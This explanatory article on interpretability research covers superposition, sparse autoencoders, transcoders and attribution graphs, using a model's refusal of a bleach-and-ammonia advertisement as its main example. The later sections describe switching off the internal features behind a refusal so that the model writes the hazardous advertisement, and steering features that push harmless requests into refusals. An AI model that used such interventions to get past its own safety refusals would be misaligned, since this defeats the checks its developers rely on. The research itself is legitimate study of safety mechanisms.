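# Abstract features in the middle layers of language models

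## What an abstract feature is and how one is extracted

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. An abstract feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears when a passage has a property that no single word carries, such as describing a danger or breaking off in the middle of an acronym. Models also contain simpler signals that respond to one particular word or raise the chance of one particular next word. Researchers report abstract features most often from a model's middle layers, between the layers that take in the text and those that produce the prediction. The study of these features is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it.

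*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Both are ordinary household products, but mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The model refused, although it would write an advertisement for either one, so it must represent something about the combination that it does not represent about either product alone. The paper attributes the refusal partly to a group of features for the dangers of mixing bleach, ammonia and related products such as vinegar.

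The refusal alone would not have shown that the model represents danger. A model could have memorised the phrase "bleach and ammonia" as a trigger, much as a spam filter matches a string, without having any internal signal for danger. Its refusal would look the same in either case, so the evidence has to come from inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers divide the stack roughly into thirds, called the early, middle and late layers.

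Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and only forwards: the vector at a given word can take in material from earlier words and none from later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a threshold or something close to one. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that a layer, leaving out some rescaling, does this at every position:

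$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{this and earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

The running total $x$ is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The model's activations are the values that the residual stream and the neurons take while the model processes a text.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The model then converts the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can use the same calculation to find which tokens' scores any direction in the residual stream would raise or lower,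 ignoring any further processing.

In the cleaning request, a signal for the pair can arise no earlier than "ammonia", because the architecture gives the position of "bleach" no access to later words. At "ammonia", attention can bring in the information that bleach came before, and an MLP neuron can combine the two. Let $a$ be 1 if the text mentions ammonia and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the same for bleach. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, gives 1 for the pair and 0 for either substance alone. This is about the simplest way to get a signal for a combination from signals for its parts. Real models presumably spread such a computation over many neurons and several layers.

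### Input features, output features and the rest

In this literature, a feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that is active when the text has some recognisable property. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that learns to imitate a model's MLP layers, to extract features from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer transformer. They classify features first by how easily a person can label them.

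Input features and output features are easy to label. Input features, common in early layers, are active on a specific token or a group of closely related tokens. Output features, common in late layers, make specific next tokens more likely. Other features, common in middle layers, are more abstract and take more work to label. To label one, Ameisen and colleagues look at the passages on which it is active, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the other features it connects to.

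Several kinds of feature are active when an 18-layer model completes an invented name, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". Three separate features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. A "say DAG" feature raises the probability of the final token. Others respond to the text being partway through an acronym, which is clear only from the bracket, the capital letter and the preceding name together.

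Each type of feature is common in certain layers, but depth is not part of its definition, so an input feature in a late layer is still an input feature. Abstract features are those left over after the easy cases have been labeled, so they may not all be the same kind of thing. An abstract feature can be defined as one that is active on a property of the context that no single token carries.

Neuronpedia is a public website with pages for individual features that researchers have extracted from openly available models. One page describes a feature of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. The feature comes from the residual stream at the entrance to layer 0, before any attention. Each vector there holds only a token and its position, so no feature there can depend on the surrounding words. Two OpenAI models both labeled the feature, in effect, as marking the word "bleach". It is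 one of 24,576 features in its set and is active on about one in 3,700 tokens.

The list of promoted tokens gives some reason to doubt the label, even though this is the easiest kind of feature to label. The fragment " ble" ranks first with a score of 3.87, while " bleach" ranks sixth with 1.27. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a feature this early should most strongly promote the token it responds to. The feature may well be for the fragment, which occurs in "bleach" and several other words.

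Neuronpedia has a page for a late-layer feature, at layer 27 of the 32 layers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The tokens it promotes most are " danger", " dangerous" and " dangers", with " hazardous" and " hazard" further down the list. It is active on 0.359% of tokens. Judged by the tokens it promotes, it is an output feature. Its label, written by GPT-4o mini, instead describes a context, phrases about hazardous situations and potential injuries. Both descriptions could be right, since "danger" is a likely next word in a passage about injuries, so the distinction between output features and abstract ones is not sharp.

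The GPT-2 and Llama features come from different models and do not form a circuit, and neither was involved in Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal. They only illustrate features at the input and output ends of a model. A feature for the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals would have to stay inactive on "bleach" alone, and it need not promote the word "danger".

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons in the MLPs mostly don't work as features, because they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active reveals almost nothing about the passage.

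The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If features lie along such directions, each feature involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests thinking of a polysemantic model as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical network in which every neuron stands for one concept.

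A case small enough to do by hand comes from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They store three colours in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{red}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

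Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. Storing a colour means multiplying each direction by the amount of its colour and adding up the results. Reading a colour back means taking the dot product of the stored point with that colour's direction and applying a ReLU. Pure red is stored at (1, 0), which gives dot products of 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. The two negative numbers are interference, the effect of an active feature on the readings of inactive ones. The ReLU sets them to zero, so pure red is recovered exactly.

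It gets worse as more colours are active at once:

| Active colours | Stored point | Readings (red, green, blue) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, −0.3, −0.6 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two colours are equally strong, the ReLU recovers the right pair at half strength, but a weak colour next to a strong one is lost. White, which is all three colours at full strength, is stored at the same point as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, with (1, 2/3, 2/3), also share a point. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. With at most two colours active, each stored point corresponds to exactly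 one set of amounts, even where a single ReLU pass gets those amounts wrong.

In the colour example all overlaps are negative, so a plain ReLU is enough. With more directions, some overlaps are positive, and an inactive feature then gets a small positive reading. To remove it, the network subtracts a fixed amount, called a negative bias, from every reading before the ReLU.

How small the overlaps can get depends on the number of features $n$ and the number of dimensions $m$. For unit vectors, the largest overlap in absolute size is at least

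$$\sqrt{\frac{n - m}{m(n - 1)}}$$

a result that mathematicians call the Welch–Rankin bound. Three directions in two dimensions give 0.5, so the colour example is as good as it could be. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the sizes in the main experiment of Bricken and colleagues, the bound is about 0.04. If every pair of directions stayed at that level, one threshold would separate active from inactive features with up to twelve active at full strength, even if all the interference fell in the least favourable direction. Typical cases are kinder, because positive and negative interference partly cancel. For features that are simply on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the tolerable number grows roughly with $\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case, if the overlaps are all equally small, and with $m/\log n$ when the active set is random.

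Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. A comparable network without the ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

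*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, also concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. The danger of mixing bleach with ammonia is presumably rare in ordinary text but clearly safety-critical, so this rule of thumb doesn't settle how a model would represent it.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that situation's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires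 in the first two situations, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, even though a single dimension has no room for overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build models without superposition by forcing very sparse activity, and they gave up on that approach because of this kind of mixing.

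### The sparse autoencoder

What they used instead was a sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, which itself stays unchanged. Its job is to rebuild each activation vector from a few features out of a large dictionary. The first half, the encoder, computes how strongly feature $i$ is active on an activation vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

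The second half, the decoder, adds the active features back together:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ has $m$ entries, one for each dimension of the activations at a token position, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The dictionary has $n$ features, usually many more than $m$. The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature, and the subscript $i$ after the bracket selects the entry for feature $i$. The vector $b_e$ holds one offset per feature and works like the negative bias in the toy case. The vector $b_d$ is a common baseline that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The vector $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in activation space, with length 1. When researchers call a direction "the feature", they usually mean $v_i$.

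Training adjusts $W_e$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and all the $v_i$ to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty. It is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, which the ReLU keeps from going negative. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The length of $v_i$ is fixed because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every $v_i$ to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

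The colour example shows why this penalty can lead to the right directions. Pure green is at (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the green direction rebuilds this point exactly using a single strength of 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary with directions along the axes (left, right, up and down) also rebuilds it exactly, but needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. If colours mostly occur one at a time, the dictionary with the true directions has a lower penalty overall.

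When red and green are both active at full strength, however, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ if the SAE uses their true directions and only $\lambda$ if it uses a separate direction for the combination. An SAE with spare units can therefore learn one for a frequent combination even if the network stores only the two parts. A unit for bleach together with ammonia, for example, might not correspond to a single feature in the network.

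Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the one-layer model, whose MLP has 512 neurons. The dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 features, and the detailed study used 4,096. In general, recovering $n$ feature strengths from only $m$ numbers has no unique answer, and only sparsity makes it possible. Even then, the exact problem is computationally intractable. Better algorithms than a single encoder pass exist, but Bricken and colleagues decided against them, partly because of the amount of data. Their other reason was that a very powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract, whereas an SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer and so should have about the same power to pick features out of superposition.

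They also looked for a single number they could use to judge whether an SAE had worked, but found none that satisfied them. The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, but not whether a feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise or whether the model uses it.

### How a probe differs

Researchers had another way of finding directions in activations well before SAEs, and the two are easy to confuse. A probe is a simple classifier for a property that the researcher names beforehand. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents chemical danger collects passages with and without it, labels them, records the model's activations and trains a classifier such as

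$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + c)$$

where $w$ is a direction that the probe learns, $c$ is an offset, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. The meaning of $w$ comes from the labels, so nobody has to guess at it afterwards. On the other hand, a probe can only find what somebody thought to look for.

An SAE needs no labelled passages and can find properties that nobody had in mind. It produces thousands or millions of numbered, unnamed directions. A person or another model must then label each direction by reading the passages on which it is active. Each label is a guess that needs its own tests.

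A probe can also detect a concept that the model itself doesn't represent. Suppose a model has one signal for bleach and one for ammonia, each at strength 1 when the word is present, and no signal for the pair. A probe can learn to add the two signals and set its threshold at 1.5. It will then detect the pair without error, but the probe is combining the signals, not the model. SAEs can go wrong in a similar way, as the red and green example showed. With either tool, finding a direction that matches a concept is some evidence that the model has the concept, but not enough to establish it.

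Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, and they took no side. Later researchers disagree. Some see abstract features as parts of the model's own computation, so that a signal for the danger of mixing chemicals forms inside the model and helps cause the refusal. More sceptical researchers see them as products of the extraction method, which would divide the same activations into different units if the dictionary or the training data changed. Others accept that models form abstractions but place them in a geometry that many activations share, rather than in any single feature.

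## The view that abstract features are parts of the model's own computation

Anthropic's interpretability team has made the fullest case that abstract features are part of a language model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of that computation, much as cells are the basic units of living things. They add that the comparison is loose, because a cell has a clear boundary and the idea of a feature is still fuzzy.

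The view can be tested. If it is right, then for the cleaning request, earlier features should cause the danger signal, the signal should affect later features, and interfering with the signal should change the answer. The team began by checking only whether a large model has abstract features that anyone can extract.

### Millions of features from one middle layer

Bricken and colleagues had worked with a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. They used the residual stream halfway through the model. It has fewer dimensions than the MLP, so training takes less compute, and it sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several layers build up together should appear there whole.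 They also expected the middle layer to contain abstract features. They chose the layer before they had any findings, and the study can't show that other layers have fewer such features.

The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million live ones. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the features were not just copies of individual neurons.

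Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features.

A feature for errors in code is one of the better examples of abstraction, because it is fairly clear whether code contains an error. It was active almost continuously on a Python variable misspelt as "rihgt", and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It was inactive on typos in English prose but active on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so it isn't a spelling detector.

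When Templeton and colleagues steered this feature to a high value on correct code, the model continued with an invented error message. Steering it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. In one variant the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on small details of the prompt.

Another feature tracks functions that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, and inactive when the code defined it as multiplication. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. The name is the same in all these cases, so the feature can't be responding to the word alone. Increasing the feature's activation on code that does no addition made the model behave as if the code added numbers.

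The steering results also cover less technical subjects. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, it wrote that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they set this feature to twice its maximum value, the model gave the word and wrote that it could not forget it. Setting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.

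This is good evidence that the directions can influence behaviour in ways that fit their labels. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them, because activations of two to ten times the maximum don't occur in ordinary use. A direction could have a large effect at those levels and little at its usual strength.

Setting an active feature to zero is a gentler and probably more relevant test. Templeton and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each ablation lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which closely match the steps a person would go through.

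Looking only for the most active features would have missed some of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength across the prompt and the California feature 97th. When the question was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Lakers feature still mattered but ablating the California feature had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses features according to the question. The researchers call the capital question a somewhat cherry-picked example. On some other prompts, the important features at this layer reflected only the input or the output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened in earlier or later layers.

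### The cross-layer transcoder

An SAE on one layer shows which features are present there, but not how earlier features produced them. Between one layer and the next, the signal passes through MLP neurons with thresholds, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. In the Bryant example, the "Lakers" and "California" features were both active at the middle layer, but an SAE on that layer alone can't show whether one led to the other.

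A transcoder deals with this by imitating the MLP. It approximates the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features in place of the neurons, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

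At layer $\ell$, the encoder computes the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then rebuilds the output of that layer's MLP, $y^{\ell}$, from the features of this layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

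The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains what each feature of layer $\ell'$ adds to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature at layer 3 therefore has one output vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the end of the model. Training makes the following loss small:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

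Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the output vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The first sum is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If the expression in the brackets is 2, the feature adds $0.96\lambda$ to the penalty. Doubling the feature's strength raises that only to about $1.00\lambda$, whereas the L1 penalty of an SAE would double, so the tanh penalty comes closer than L1 to counting the active features.

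Letting features write to many layers makes the explanations shorter. Models often strengthen the same piece of information repeatedly across layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer has a new feature each time. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark", the separate transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merged them into features at layer 1, which is easier to read but open to the objection that CLTs skip steps the model really takes.

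The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it doesn't capture a fair amount of what the MLPs do.

Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs in their 18-layer model with the outputs of a CLT and ran this replacement model by itself. It predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test passages. The test left out passages where the original predicted the wrong token or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text.

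### From the transcoder to an attribution graph

Agreement on half of the passages is not enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers build a local replacement model that corrects the CLT's errors. They measure the gap between each MLP's real output and the CLT's version and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original model's run. Attention patterns are the numbers that set how much each position takes in from earlier ones.

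The local replacement model is built to give exactly the same output as the original model on one particular prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two arrive at the output in the same way.

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible output tokens and the corrections, which are called error nodes. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

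$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. With the MLPs replaced and the attention patterns fixed, only multiplications and additions lie between the two features, so the connection is a single number:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

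The source is at layer $\ell_s$ and the target at layer $\ell_t$. The vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction to which the target responds. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry a vector from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. All the edges into a target add up to its input before the threshold:

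$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

For example, suppose a danger feature has a threshold of 1.5. A "bleach" feature has strength 2 and a connection of 0.5 to the danger feature, an "ammonia" feature has strength 3 and a connection of 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.3. The danger feature's input is 1.0 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.9, so it is active. Without bleach, the input falls to 0.9 and the feature is inactive. The graph for the full prompt would have an edge of 1.0 from "bleach" and 1.2 from "ammonia".

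Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can label them. If a large part of the explanation depends on them, researchers cannot trace that part any further back. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a deliberately garbled request for malicious software. Almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

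Holding the attention patterns fixed also limits what the graph can explain. It shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter beside 1945 but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Likewise, a graph for the cleaning request can show that information about bleach reached a later position, but not why attention moved it there.

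Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the table of rescaled weights, the influence of every node on every other over all possible paths is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the "ammonia" feature supplies 40% of the input to a danger feature, which supplies 50% of the input to the output token. The path from "ammonia" through the danger feature to the output then has an influence of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges.

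The result can still have hundreds of nodes, many of which have nearly the same function. The researchers sort the nodes by hand into groups they call supernodes. They tried automatic clustering, but it did not give the groupings they needed.

This fits somewhat poorly with the simplest version of the view, in which each concept has one feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs gave narrower features, so more training of the same kind would not obviously help. In practice, the part of the computation that a study identifies is a group of features that a person has chosen.

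### The request for a cleaning advertisement

The request in the study by Lindsey and colleagues was "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Fine-tuning has taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin its refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers built the graph backwards from the word "I". They found these groups:

| Group | What its features are about | Role in the graph |
|---|---|---|
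| Words of the request | "clean", "bleach", "ammonia" | Start of the path |
| Conversation format | A human has made a request and the assistant should reply | Supports the default refusal and holds back warnings |
| Danger of mixing | Bleach with ammonia, and related products such as vinegar | Raises the refusal groups and the warning group |
| Harmful request | A human asking for something harmful | Raises "assistant should refuse" |
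| Assistant should refuse | A refusal being the right reply | Raises "I" in a refusal |
| "I" in a refusal | The opening word of a refusal | Raises the token "I" |
| Warning the user | The assistant cautioning someone | Normally inhibited by the conversation and refusal groups |

The word features are input features, the group for "I" consists of output features, and the groups in between are abstract. Lindsey and colleagues note that the three groups leading to "I" have no sharp boundaries between them, so the chain's clear divisions are partly a result of how it is presented.

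The warning group is more surprising, because a warning would be a sensible reply to this request. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that the apology suppresses the warning.

They then ablated three of the groups in turn, and each time the model gave a different kind of answer instead of the standard refusal. Without the danger group, it wrote an advertisement. Without the harmful-request group, it wrote something like a public safety announcement, and without the conversation group, it gave an immediate warning.

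The safety announcement is probably the most informative of these. The model no longer treated the request as one to refuse, but it still wrote about the danger, so information about the chemicals must be at least partly separate from the classification of the request inside the model. We would not expect this if the model had only memorised a direct link from the phrase "bleach and ammonia" to an apology. The immediate warning also fits the graph, since the conversation group had been suppressing the warning features.

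The model eventually added a warning even to the advertisement. The researchers did not apply the ablations to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own answer, so the danger signal could presumably form again there. Tests with other wordings are needed to determine whether the danger group responds to the hazard itself or to familiar ways of writing about it, since none of the ablations can distinguish the two.

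### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. Even in those examples, they say, the graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cleaning request therefore shows that a model can use an abstract danger signal in its computation, but not how often models do so.

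The graph describes the replacement model, so evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself has to come from the ablations. The researchers settled on their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so the results could not influence those choices. They then altered a group's contribution to the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, held those outputs fixed, and ran the original model from there.

The result of such a test is partly trivial because, while attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from how the edge was calculated. Effects further along the chain are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

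The strength of the interventions is a more serious worry. The researchers often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value to change the output, because setting them to zero was not enough. If a group of features carried the whole signal, zeroing it should be enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features play the expected roles but capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger intervention has to make up for the rest. That is plausible, but a strong negative intervention could also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the mechanism. The researchers also typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look cleaner than a single planned test would.

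In broader checks across 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly.

In a separate test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer. Short paths in a graph therefore deserve more confidence than long ones, and the path from two chemical names to an apology is fairly long.

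### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt. If abstract features are parts of the model, the connections between them should also turn up elsewhere. The CLT offers a way to look for this, because its weights do not depend on the prompt. Leaving out attention, the fixed connection between two features is the dot product of everything the source writes before the target's layer with the direction to which the target responds:

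$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Taken directly, these global weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active on the same text. This is the interference of the colour example again, now between features at different layers. Ameisen and colleagues correct for it with statistics from real text:

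$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many tokens, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average strength of the source when the target is active, with more weight where the target is stronger. If the two are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection disappears.

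The correction underestimates inhibition. When one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the formula shrinks the inhibitory connection between them. It could miss cases like the suppressed warning features in the cleaning example.

Lindsey and colleagues started from a general feature for harmful requests and traced the corrected weights backwards to features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals. These features were not specific to conversations with an assistant. When they traced the weights forwards, they found refusal features deeper in the model.

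As a check, they made attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a dataset of harmful requests, and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these also had strong global connections with one another.

The recurring features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that the model has more than a single yes-or-no detector for harm. Some features respond to specific dangerous subjects, such as backdoors in hacking, and are active mostly in ordinary text. These feed into other features that respond to many kinds of harmful request and are active mostly in conversations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about specific harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general signal.

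Features recur across 200 prompts, so the cleaning example is less likely to be the result of a lucky choice of prompt. But this check mostly supports the general end of the chain. There is no reason to expect a feature for mixing cleaning products to be influential in a request about blackmail, so ranking features by their average influence over 200 requests provides little evidence about whether the danger group is a stable unit.

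### Topic features upstream of refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Most of this evidence comes from one company's work on its own models. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looks for a similar structure in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It reports on a two-week research sprint and some later experiments, which used publicly available SAEs and a different method from the attribution graph.

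The method builds on work by Arditi and colleagues from 2024, who found that in many chat models one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether the model refuses. The researchers measured how strongly this direction was present at the last token of the prompt at layer 15. Calling that measurement $r$, they computed its gradient with respect to the activations $x$ at layer 5, which gives the small change at layer 5 that would raise $r$ fastest. They then compared the gradient with the direction $v_i$ of each SAE feature:

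$$g_i = v_i \cdot \nabla_x\, r$$

If $g_i$, summed over the tokens of the prompt, is large and positive, making feature $i$ more active would push the model towards refusing.

They applied this to three harmless requests that they wrote to be near the border of what Gemma refuses. The requests were for a strategy for hugging someone, help with a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. Gemma answered all three normally.

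For the laboratory request, the top features included ones for infectious disease, death and apocalyptic themes. For the payment request, they included scams, concealment and fakes, and for the hug request, sexual content and domination. The features with the most negative values for the hug request were about friendly gestures, farewells and greetings, which would make the request look more innocent.

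The researchers then steered some of the top features, adding each one to the prompt at about the highest strength seen in ordinary text. Gemma now refused, usually for a reason that matched the feature. The infectious-disease feature made it mention a potentially dangerous pathogen, and the scam feature made it decline to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal direction.

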